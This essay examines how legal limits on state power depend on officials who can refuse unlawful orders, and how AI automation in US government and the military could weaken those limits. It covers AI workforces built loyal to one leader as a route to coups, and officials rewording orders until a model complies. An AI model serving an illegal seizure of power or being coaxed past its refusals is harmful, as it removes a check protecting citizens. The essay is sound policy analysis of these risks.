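# Laws that depend on human refusal, and what automation does to them

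## How laws rely on people who can refuse

A president or prime minister gives an order, but soldiers, police officers, clerks and lawyers carry it out, and any of them may refuse openly, resign, stall or report the order to someone outside. Many legal limits on state power depend on people being able to do this, sometimes by design and sometimes only because the drafters could not imagine a government without staff. Software and machines now do a growing share of official work, a change that would leave some of these limits intact but make others much weaker in practice, even if they remained law.

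### One order, from the president to the street

Suppose a US president orders the detention of several hundred people who are protesting peacefully in an American city. The order is unlawful, meaning that carrying it out would break domestic or international law. The First Amendment protects peaceful assembly, and the Fourth forbids arrests without good reason to suspect a crime. The president heads the executive branch, which carries out the laws, and commands the armed forces. Congress writes the laws, controls federal spending and can remove a president through impeachment. The courts can declare the detentions illegal and order the government to stop, but only after somebody brings a case. On the afternoon of the protest, then, neither Congress nor a judge is there to stop the detentions. The people who could stop them by refusing to carry out the order nearly all work for the president.

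The order goes first to a cabinet secretary, probably the head of Homeland Security (whose department includes immigration and border officers) or of Defense. The president can dismiss either at will, and either can resign. Neither has the broad immunity from prosecution for official acts that the Supreme Court gave presidents in 2024. The secretary will want a government lawyer to write a legal justification for the order, which the lawyer can refuse to do.

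If the secretary sends troops, the Posse Comitatus Act applies. This 1878 criminal statute prohibits using the armed forces to enforce the law without express authority. Military law also obliges soldiers to obey orders only if they are lawful. If the secretary sends civilian officers instead, they belong to the civil service, which has roughly two million employees, most of whom stay when presidents change. Civil service law bars managers from punishing an employee for refusing to break the law, and a federal criminal statute punishes officials who wilfully violate constitutional rights.

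Carrying out an order to arrest people takes more than the officers on the street. Before they arrive, analysts compile names and addresses, and planners find vans and cells. Afterwards, drivers transport the detainees, guards hold them, a clerk enters the bookings and a prosecutor decides on charges. A judge normally reviews an arrest without a warrant within two days. If the judge orders a release, the court also depends on officials to do as the law requires, including the guard who has to unlock the door.

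### Three ways a law can rely on people

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists three things that might make these subordinates resist: job protection if they refuse to break the law, the risk that a later president's prosecutors will charge them, and their own moral and political commitments. The first two come from statutes and the third from character. Statutes also rely on refusal through their wording, so there are three things to look for in any provision: job protection, criminal liability, and wording that relies on people who can refuse.

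Some legal limits are written for people, using words such as "member", "officer", "employee" or "troops". Such a rule clearly applies to a sergeant who makes an arrest, but it is much less clear how it applies to a program that selects whom to arrest. A court might hold that the rule binds whoever switched the program on, or that it does not cover the case at all. Other limits avoid this problem because they bind the government itself. For example, an unreasonable seizure violates the Fourth Amendment whether an officer or a machine carries it out.

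Some penalties work by frightening the people who carry out orders. A prison term for violating protesters' rights has most of its effect before any trial, because officers worry that they could be prosecuted under a later president. The deterrent was never complete, since a president can pardon federal crimes. An AI system that takes an officer's place has no career or liberty to lose. The people who gave the order and set up the system can still be prosecuted, but there are fewer of them, and they are likely to be closer to the president.

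Whistleblower laws and bans on retaliation work only if an insider knows of wrongdoing and is willing to report it. O'Keefe and colleagues credit conscientious insiders with exposing the My Lai massacre, in which US soldiers killed Vietnamese civilians, and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They expect AI systems in government to report nothing by default, because agencies will have them built to keep secrets. This is a forecast about what agencies will buy, and a legislature could require systems that report. Without such a requirement, whistleblower laws will have nobody to protect once software does the employees' work.

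A provision can rely on people in more than one of these ways, and automation can indirectly weaken even a provision that relies on them in none. The Fourth Amendment, for example, would apply in full to an automated round-up. But the protesters' lawyers would need to find out what happened and get before a judge in time, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that fast, coordinated machine action could be over before a court can stop it. The protesters could then only sue for compensation, and such suits are hard to win against the federal government.

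### Full and partial automation

Under full automation, an order can take effect without anyone having to carry it out. No state has reached this point, and it is useful mainly as a thought experiment, because removing every subordinate at once shows which laws depended on them. Governments are moving into partial automation, in which machines do most of the work and fewer people than before must cooperate, and its effects are harder to assess.

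The fewer people an order requires, the less likely it is that any of them will refuse or report it. Suppose the round-up needs 200 people, each with an independent 2 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. With 10 people, it drops to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A leader who needs only ten people can also choose them carefully. If that lowers each person's chance to half a percent, the chance that at least one refuses or reports falls to roughly 5 percent, so most of the check is gone even though ten people are still involved.

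Real people do not decide independently, since both refusal and obedience spread through a unit. One refusal usually does not stop an order either, because a commander can turn to the next soldier. The arithmetic fits reporting best, where one person with a document can be enough. However, if only a few engineers can run a system, they may be harder to replace than any rifleman, and one of them could halt the whole operation. The effect of partial automation therefore depends a good deal on who is left and how quickly a leader could do without them.

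Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, make the same point about offices. A new president's sweeping orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do, and there are so many public servants that any change is slow. Changing an AI system's instructions is far easier than firing and replacing tens of thousands of people. People disagree about whether that slowness is worth keeping.

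Partial automation can also weaken refusal without removing any officials, by changing what they see. The detention example already includes automated steps of this kind. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes several tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ELITE, made by the software company Palantir, uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants. Another tool sorts incoming tips. Mobile Fortify, a phone app, compares faces and fingerprints with government records, and according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), agents have used it while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. An officer still makes the arrest and can still decline to. But an officer who gets an address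 from a screen may know less about why the person is on the list than one who worked through the file, and it is hard to refuse an order as unlawful without knowing the facts that make it unlawful.

Software can also make quiet resistance easier to catch. Delay, the least visible form of refusal, depends on superiors not noticing it. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, has suggested using AI to keep the execution of policy in line with "presidential intent". It also describes an early case, in which a federal agency for children and families uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

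### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Most accounts of AI in the US government cite the figure 3,611, which is the number of AI "use cases" in OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025. OMB compiled the inventory from agencies' own reports and posted it on GitHub. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) dates the last update to 14 April 2026. A use case is an application, such as a voice bot for a call centre or a tool that summarises clinical records, so the total does not measure how many officials these applications replace.

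Many of the projects are not in operation. The inventory includes planned uses and pilots, and agencies have already retired about 9 percent of the projects, according to FedScoop. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), counts 1,818 deployed or in pilot, half the total. The growth rate is also uncertain. GovExec gives a rise of 105 percent over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent, because they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec uses 1,757, and the Brookings percentage implies about 2,100. Part of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed in any major way.

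The inventory's omissions matter more here than its padding. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are among the places where employees' refusal would matter most. GAO, Congress's audit office, left the Defense Department out of part of its review of AI inventories because of that exemption. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report common commercial tools separately and in consolidated form, so an office chatbot with ten thousand users does not have to appear in the inventory's count of 3,611. According to Brookings, the data also leave out AI work by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team the administration set up in 2025.

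Agencies label 445 of the uses "high-impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. The label is a poor measure of where machines have replaced people in making decisions, because partial automation tends to fall just short of the definition. Homeland Security judged that ELITE was not high-impact, reasoning that it only supplies addresses. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

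AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves as an office worker might, have spread fastest at the Pentagon. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used its AI portal and about 500,000 use it nearly every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another official. Staff built more than 103,000 agents within five weeks of getting a tool for building them, according to *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agents had run for 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven each on average, so a large share were probably experiments. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests using them for clerical work: writing after-action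 reports, turning images into memos and analysing financial data.

Other deployments come closer to replacing staff. Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 agents already run autonomously at the agency, which supplies the armed forces. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. Such teams defend military networks. According to Lawrence, human operators check each agent's work and retrain it before it moves on, and the command's general speaks of learning how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

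Staff cuts also push agencies towards automation. An Agriculture Department technology manager said in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop had become "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", though he would give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, also quotes an adviser at the border agency who wants to keep people in the loop. But ICE retired a tool that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

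An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. For decades, navies have had guns that can do this against incoming missiles. The newer development is organisational. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched an "Agent Network" for battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people meant to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics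 warn*). If they are right, a person could still have the formal power to refuse a strike but not the time to use it.

Detaining a crowd still takes officers on the street, drivers and guards. People also give the AI agents their tasks, check their output and sign the legal opinions, and the Pentagon's own AI chief says a shortage of computing capacity keeps it from going faster. The software has also involved new people who may be able to refuse, namely companies' engineers and executives, since contractors had a part in 72 percent of the deployed uses whose builders Brookings could identify. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and GovExec reports that the administration then ordered federal agencies to drop the company's products. The Pentagon's portal offers models from three of Anthropic's competitors.

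## Whether officials' refusal is a check worth keeping

Losing the people who can refuse an order matters only if their refusals do some good. Political theorists have long argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people under them, and several recent writers think AI could end that dependence. Others question whether this would be a loss, since voters choose the leaders but not the staff.

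### Why rulers have needed cooperation

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber said that lasting rule requires control of an administrative staff and the material means of government, including those needed for violence. The staff obey partly because they accept the ruler's authority as legitimate, but also for pay and social honour. A ruler who cannot keep supplying these may lose the staff.

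Modern officials also have a reason to say no to the ruler. According to Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, officials are not the ruler's personal servants but accept a duty to the purpose of their office in return for a secure living. They are protected against arbitrary dismissal so that they can do their work impersonally. A tax inspector who thinks of the job this way has grounds to refuse when a prime minister wants a rival audited. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Weber for the view that this partial independence is a structural feature of modern government, not just a side effect of its complexity.

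Weber's work supports the claim that rulers need officials, but it gives little reason to expect many of them to refuse orders. He thought bureaucracy had spread because it worked better than the alternatives, and he listed "strict subordination" among its merits, along with speed and precision. In *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909* (Weber, 1909), he complained that each man "becomes a little cog in the machine" and cares only about becoming a bigger one.

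In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) observed that governments have always had far better weapons than the people who rise up against them, yet revolutions sometimes succeed. She argued that the government's advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use the weapons, which depends on opinion and on how many people share it. She allowed that "robot soldiers" might be an exception, because they could let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

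Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used this argument in calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, warning that they would suit autocrats. Even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and a leader with such weapons would no longer need to fear such a revolt.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, extends the argument to all government work. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, which spreads some power through society. Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could build an AI workforce to be loyal to one person from the start. A leader with such a workforce would need few allies and could later replace them too.

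O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems in government to be obedient unless the law requires otherwise. Forethought is a little more hopeful, because it expects public scrutiny to push developers towards systems that also follow the law. But it thinks this pressure could fail in several ways. Leaders have an interest in loyal systems and enough legitimate authority to insist on them. Laws, instructions and ethical norms conflict, so it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do when, say, a president and a court disagree. A war or other emergency could also end the scrutiny early.

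The full argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can replace soldiers, which is close to full automation. However, Forethought notes that small forces have decided past coups when the rest of the army stayed out, so the check could weaken even if an army were only partly automated.

### Control without replacing anyone

Rozenshtein's version, in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), requires much less technology. The "unitary executive" is the constitutional theory that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. Lawyers have mostly argued about whether the president may dismiss officials at will. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks practical obstacles to presidential control have always mattered more. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former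 general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, who may stall, misread their instructions or not know what the president wants.

Rozenshtein proposes training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run memos and recommendations through it to check that they fit the president's priorities. Presidents have been able to attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could produce a presidential view on a wetlands permit or an organic food label. Staff could keep it accurate by periodically showing the president a sample of its decisions. As a crude precedent, he cites the Department of Government Efficiency's use of Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email in early 2025.

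This partial automation could leave every official in their job. They would still write the memos but would need the model's approval before acting on them.

Rulers have used technology to bypass their officials before. Weber mentions telegraph officials in Persia who reported on the provinces directly to the Shah instead of through the local authorities. Lincoln used the telegraph to command his generals from Washington, but Rozenshtein remarks in Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that General McClellan could ignore the messages. Software that can block a subordinate's decision makes it harder to disobey in this way.

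Goldsmith, a law professor who questioned Rozenshtein in that conversation, doubts that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. He also questioned how a model could reliably learn a president's preferences, citing a second US strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025. Donald Trump said afterwards that he would not have wanted the strike, but Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would "absolutely" have ordered it. Rozenshtein replied that the model would matter most in routine decisions that no political appointee is watching, and would only have to follow the president's wishes better than officials do now. He said even a 10 percent more powerful executive would be "a massively big deal". This modest claim is easier to defend than the lecture's picture of complete control, and even that smaller increase in power would make quiet resistance harder.

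### How much depends on independence

Suppose an unlawful order can be carried out only if 20 people all comply, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that the order goes ahead depends heavily on how their decisions are related and on what the leader can do about a refusal.

| Who must comply | Calculation | Chance the order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people deciding independently | 0.9²⁰ | 12% |
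| 2 people deciding independently | 0.9² | 81% |
| One AI model copied into all 20 posts | 0.9 | 90% |
| 20 people, with each refuser replaced once | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |

The AI figure assumes that the model has the same 10 percent chance of refusing as a person, and that every copy gives the same answer. Real copies vary somewhat because they receive different information and their outputs are partly random. But they share their training, so the copies in 20 posts may almost all make the same decision.

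The 12 percent figure is too low if Arendt is right about shared opinion, because people's refusals will then cluster. Suppose that half the time the whole unit sees the order as routine and nobody refuses, and half the time it sees the order as an outrage and each person has a 20 percent chance of refusing. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 10 percent, but the order now goes ahead about 51 percent of the time. Most of the protection in the first row came from assuming that the 20 people decide separately.

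Replacing officials who refuse weakens the check even more. A leader who can replace each refuser once gets the order carried out 82 percent of the time, and a second round of replacements raises this to 98 percent. Shared opinion helps the check in this case, because the replacements are likely to be outraged too. In the clustered example, a leader who replaces each refuser once succeeds 72 percent of the time instead of 82. A unit whose members think alike is therefore a weaker safeguard when a single refusal can stop an order, but a stronger one when the commander has many substitutes.

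On these numbers, 20 easily replaced people are not a much better check than one AI model that the leader cannot replace. But a leader probably could replace or adjust the model. It is dangerous to ask soldiers in advance whether they would take part in a crime, but an official can try an order on a model privately and reword it until the model complies. Forethought suggests that military leaders could use other AI systems to draft the justification.

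A copied model could also be a better safeguard than people. If developers trained it to refuse plainly illegal orders 95 percent of the time, and nobody could tamper with it, such an order would go ahead 5 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent with the 20 independent people. Buying from several suppliers would restore some independence, and Forethought recommends this for armed forces. If four unrelated models each covered five posts and had the original 10 percent chance of refusing, the order would go ahead 66 percent of the time. Most of that benefit would disappear if the four suppliers built on the same underlying model.

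### The case against resistance

This arithmetic is the same whether the order is good or bad. The 20 people could be refusing to round up protesters, or they could be blocking a pollution rule that voters had just endorsed. Goldsmith told Rozenshtein, "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't," and presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to bring officials under control. If officials quietly cancel a policy, they cheat the people who voted for it, and those people cannot vote the officials out.

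The Supreme Court has made a similar argument, reasoning that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. Rozenshtein thinks this is a poor argument, but says that if the president's mandate really is unique, a system that applied presidential preferences to millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He means this as a warning, though a supporter of the unitary executive could welcome that result. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that a more obedient executive branch might be more efficient and democratically responsive.

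Officials' independence has protected injustice as well as liberty. After 1954, Southern officials used their positions to resist the law by obstructing school desegregation. Officials with secure jobs also look after their own interests. Weber (1922), in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, observed that the public tends to support job security for officials because any limit on a superior's arbitrary power looks like less domination. But he thought this helped officials become a separate status group.

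Disobedience can also destroy a democracy. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government needs soldiers who will follow the general instead. Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, cites coups in Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2006 and 2014, which the armed forces justified as protecting society or restoring order. Those generals could not have used machines that reliably obeyed the elected government. Forethought worries that an elected leader, or whoever else controls the machines, could turn them against the constitution. Automation could make one of these kinds of coup harder and the other easier, depending on whose orders the machines accept.

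Machines might also obey the law better than people do. A superior could not make a machine break the law by threatening to dismiss it. Human Rights Watch accepts that robots would not attack civilians out of fear or rage, although it considers human compassion the more important safeguard. Rozenshtein acknowledges that automated law enforcement could be more consistent, accurate and just than decisions made by millions of fallible officials.

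However, consistency is a virtue only if the rule is right. Rozenshtein gives the example of a model that scores asylum applications. One president could tune it to reject everybody, and the next to accept nearly everybody. The model would treat like cases alike under both presidents, but the asylum statute might have little influence on either result.

Goldsmith asked why anyone should speak of dictatorship if voters elect the president and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein replied that this argument relies heavily on the second condition. Developers do not yet know how to make an AI system follow the law reliably, and Congress may lack the power or the will to require it. He also mentioned the view that the president, Congress and permanent officials together represent the public better than a president alone. He conceded that the dispute then depends on one's views of the unitary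 executive and democratic theory.

That concession is broader than it needs to be. Even on the strongest view of presidential control, an election gives the winner authority to make policy only within the law. The democratic objection therefore has great force against officials who resist lawful orders, but very little against those who refuse unlawful ones.

### Unlawful orders and unwelcome ones

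Military writers have long argued about when officers may refuse orders. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes three positions: officers may refuse only clearly illegal orders, may also refuse on grounds of conscience, or may resist whenever they disagree with the wider policy. The dispute intensified in 2025, after the philosopher Graham Parsons resigned from the US Military Academy at West Point. He had argued that officers may have a duty to resist some extraordinary orders even if those orders are not patently illegal. Both he and his critics appealed to the ideal of a neutral military. Fissell (2026) traces this ideal to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wanted the armed forces to be "politically sterile and neutral".

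Schake (2025) argues in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations* that a military that judges which lawful orders are good for democracy has already become a political power. She compares it to the soldiers who came to decide political outcomes in ancient Rome. In her view, officers who cannot accept a lawful order may either obey or resign, and courts and the legislature should make the order unlawful if it would damage democracy. Smith adds that officers have no training as constitutional judges, that the law presumes orders to be lawful, and that deliberate delay is a punishable offence. But he accepts that soldiers should refuse to launch a coup or shoot unarmed, peaceful protesters.

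The two sides therefore agree about manifestly unlawful orders, which are so plainly illegal that a person of ordinary understanding would know it. In *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (2025), Parsons limits disobedience to emergencies and to passive refusal by people who accept their punishment, so he does not claim a general veto over policy either. He admits that others could misuse even this limited permission, and that he has been too vague about when it applies.

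Parsons's main example is South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The declaration did not meet all the legal requirements, but ordinary soldiers could not have known that on the night. Parsons concludes that the order was not patently illegal, that the soldiers were right to hold back, and that his critics must say the soldiers should have stormed the building. This is unfair to Smith, who had already made an exception for coups, and a soldier told to break into the legislature might well recognise one. Still, the example exposes a weakness in the distinction, because whether an order is lawful can be hardest to tell when a soldier has to decide, and the legislature may be closed by the time a court rules.

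Schake relies on refusal more than she seems to. Her two tests of healthy civil-military relations are whether the president can dismiss anyone and whether the military will carry out policies it dislikes. An army of machines built to obey the president would pass both. Yet her remedy for dangerous orders is to make them unlawful, which works only if the armed forces then stop obeying them. She can assume that many human soldiers would, but someone would have to make sure in advance that machines did too.

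Most everyday resistance is harder to classify, because it consists of delay. An official who stalls an order may think it illegal or may just dislike it, and outsiders can't tell which. Much of this friction obstructs lawful policy, and the democratic objection applies fully to that part, though Rozenshtein asks whether such friction is "a feature, not a bug". Open refusal with a stated reason is easier to defend, because a court or a superior can examine the reason and overrule the refusal.

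One kind of leniency seems to be built into the law. Congress has written harsh penalties into many statutes on the understanding that prosecutors and agencies would concentrate on serious cases and let most minor ones go. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically generates an enforcement action against each person. Every action could be lawful, but the combined effect would be harsher than Congress intended. A rule that protected only the refusal of unlawful orders would not prevent this. Congress could lower the penalties to suit full enforcement, but it would have to go through thousands of criminal statutes.

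## Limits on the use of soldiers at home and in war

If the president in the detention example sends soldiers instead of immigration officers, the main legal obstacle is the Posse Comitatus Act. A posse comitatus is the group of people a sheriff may call out to help keep order. The current version of the Act, *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021) in the U.S. Code, punishes anyone who wilfully "uses any part of" those five services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The Act does not apply where the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises the use.

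### Who breaks the Posse Comitatus Act

The Act punishes "whoever" uses the troops, so it is aimed more at the person giving orders than at the soldiers who make the arrests. Automation does not change this, because "whoever" covers a general who sends robots into a crowd as much as one who sends a platoon.

Prosecutors would struggle to use the Posse Comitatus Act against a president, however. When Congress passed it in 1878, it was mainly worried about US marshals, the federal courts' police, who had been calling out troops on their own initiative. Many Southern members also resented the federal soldiers who had policed their elections after the Civil War. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* recounts that the Senate Judiciary Committee later told President Arthur that the Act did not stop a president from using the Army under its own commanders.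 Courts today do apply the Act to deployments that a president orders, but presidents have broad immunity from prosecution, so the threat of prison falls on the secretaries, generals and colonels who pass the order down.

Prosecutors have hardly ever carried out that threat. The Congressional Research Service found no officially reported prosecution as of 2018, and apparently only two of any kind, both soon after the Act passed. It attributes compliance to "military self-restraint". Mirasola's *The War on Drugs and Trump's Domestic Uses of the Military* gives an example from 1981, when a congressman, Harold Sawyer, complained that many lower-level commanders were reluctant to help the police with drug cases because they feared prosecution. Sawyer wanted looser rules and may have exaggerated, but Congress took the problem seriously enough to change the law. The Act had restrained the army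 because many officers separately decided not to risk breaking it, and an automated force would have fewer officers to make that decision.

The word "willfully" could weaken the Act further. The Congressional Research Service doubts that a court would convict anyone who had not deliberately disregarded the law. A commander who switches on an automated patrol system could deny having intended any detention it then makes, whereas one who orders a platoon to arrest people plainly intends the arrests. No court has considered this defence.

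What counts as a "part" of the Army is also uncertain. A single soldier counts, and so does a National Guard unit in federal service. (The National Guard consists of state forces that a president can sometimes take over.) Courts have mostly treated the Army's civilian employees as part of it too. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, disagrees, and has also advised that soldiers are not "part of" the armed forces while they work under civilian command and outside the military chain of command. If that is right, the government could easily say the same of a machine in the same position.

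The Act has many exceptions. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* counts 26 statutes that let the military execute the law. The Act also doesn't cover Guard soldiers who remain under their governor's command, even when the president requested their mission and the federal government pays for it. Executive branch lawyers have added unwritten exceptions, including one for actions with a mainly military purpose. The administration has relied on similar reasoning to let soldiers detain migrants in "national defense areas" along the Mexican border. According to Cushing's *DOJ Issues Memo Saying There's Nothing Illegal About The Military Arresting Migrants* (2026), the Justice Department defended those arrests in a 2026 memo.

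### Soldiers and their equipment

After the 1973 siege of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, courts had to distinguish for the first time between using soldiers and using their equipment. Some 200 members of the American Indian Movement had occupied the village. Military advisers recommended against sending troops, so about 350 federal officers went instead. The Army lent them equipment and gave them advice, and the Air Force photographed the area from above. Prosecutors later charged occupiers with obstructing officers "lawfully engaged" in their duties. The defendants argued that the officers had not been acting lawfully because their use of the military violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

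The judges who heard these cases disagreed about the equipment. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), Judge Bogue of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota held that the Act forbids only the "direct active use" of troops and that police could use Army equipment of any kind. He took this reading almost word for word from *United States v. Jaramillo*, decided the year before. He reasoned that nobody had mentioned equipment in the 1878 debates, and that a later statute let government departments buy supplies from one another. He also thought it would be absurd to free looters after a flood because police had used borrowed Army vehicles to arrest them.

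*Red Feather* also divides soldiers' roles into active and passive. Arrests, searches, interviews with witnesses and the pursuit of an escaped prisoner are active, and the Act forbids them. In passive roles, soldiers may give advice, take aerial photographs, deliver and maintain equipment, and train the police to use it.

This was one trial judge's ruling, and other readings were plausible. In *Military Participation in Civilian Law Enforcement*, published the same month in the FBI's own bulletin, Laturno (1975) interpreted the Act as forbidding military help "by either personnel or equipment". The Congressional Research Service also observes that, in the abstract, a tank seems to be "part of" the Army even after the police have borrowed it.

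Judge Bogue's argument from the debates of 1878 is much weaker when applied to autonomous machines. Congress had no reason to mention equipment, because a rifle or wagon could not arrest anyone, so a ban on using soldiers was in effect a ban on using the Army's force. The two bans differ only when equipment can follow and stop a person by itself.

Congress settled most of the Wounded Knee questions in 1981 with provisions that treat soldiers and equipment differently. Section 272 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Defense to make "any equipment" available to federal, state or local police. Section 275 requires the Secretary to issue regulations that prevent "direct participation by a member" of four services (the Army, the Marine Corps, the Navy and the Air Force) in searches, arrests and similar activities. Congress added the Space Force to the Posse Comitatus Act but has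 never added it to section 275. Read literally, section 275 may therefore not cover members of the Space Force, and it more clearly does not cover robots.

The Defense Department's regulations go further than the statute requires. They bar crowd control, checkpoints, surveillance of individuals and the use of force except in defence of people, and they also cover contractors' work. Because these rules describe activities, they would apply to machines more readily than section 275 does. But a Secretary of Defense can change them without Congress's approval.

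The executive branch has also read the word "search" narrowly. In 1991 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that soldiers could use infrared cameras to monitor private property from the air for the police. It reasoned that section 275 covers at most searches that involve physical contact, and perhaps only those likely to cause a "direct confrontation between military personnel and civilians". On the narrower reading, a robot could search a house without breaking the rule, because no military personnel would be present.

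*United States v. Dreyer*, however, suggests that these rules still apply to partly automated work as long as an identifiable member of the forces is running the software. A naval investigator looking for child pornography had run a program that searched computers throughout Washington State, whether or not their owners had any link to the military. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was direct military involvement in civilian policing and broke the regulations. Although the program did most of the searching, the judges readily attributed its work to the investigator. They nevertheless let prosecutors use the evidence.

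### A patrol system run by the army, then lent to the police

Suppose the Army builds a patrol system of 200 drones and small ground robots. They watch the streets around a federal building, recognise people on a list, follow them and block their way until the police arrive. A dozen soldiers supervise the machines. After a month the Army lends the system to the city police.

Police forces already use simpler machines. *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) reports that at least 347 state and local emergency services had drones by April 2017. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. The table applies the statutes to the more advanced system, assuming no exception such as the Insurrection Act is in force.

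| How the system runs | Likely result under the statutes | Have courts ruled on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers direct each stop remotely | Breaks the Posse Comitatus Act, because soldiers take an active part in seizures | Not for robots, but rulings on soldiers' active roles are close |
| Soldiers supervise, and the machines choose whom to stop | Probably breaks the Act | No; *Dreyer* is the nearest case |
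| A commander switches it on, and no other soldier is involved | Breaks the Act only if machines are a "part" of the Army | No |
| The police borrow it and run it themselves | Lawful under section 272 and *Red Feather* | Only for ordinary equipment |
| The police run it, and Army engineers update its software and lists | Depends on whether the updates are maintenance or participation | No |

The hardest case is one in which the commander is the only soldier involved. The Act's phrase "any part of" is broad, and one test that courts developed after Wounded Knee is whether citizens were subjected to military power that was "regulatory, prescriptive, or compulsory in nature". Being stopped by an Army robot seems to meet that test. However, courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and *Red Feather* excludes equipment "of any type or kind". That ruling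 concerned equipment that civilian officers had borrowed, whereas here the Army itself would be enforcing the law. The Act was meant to stop this, so the better reading is probably that it applies. That reading rests on the Act's text and history, and a government lawyer could write a respectable opinion against it.

Section 275 would be little help in that case. It restricts support that the military gives to civilian police, and the robots would not be "members" of a military service.

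Lending the system to police changes the legal result, even if the machines keep stopping the same people on the same streets. Section 273 would also let the Army train officers to use it. The loan must not harm military readiness, the borrower must normally repay the cost, and section 272 requires the loan to comply with "other applicable law", but none of these conditions limits what the machines do. When Congress passed section 272, a police force could use lent equipment only as far as it had officers to operate it, and each officer could refuse. A patrol system largely operates itself, so the same permission now transfers much more power.

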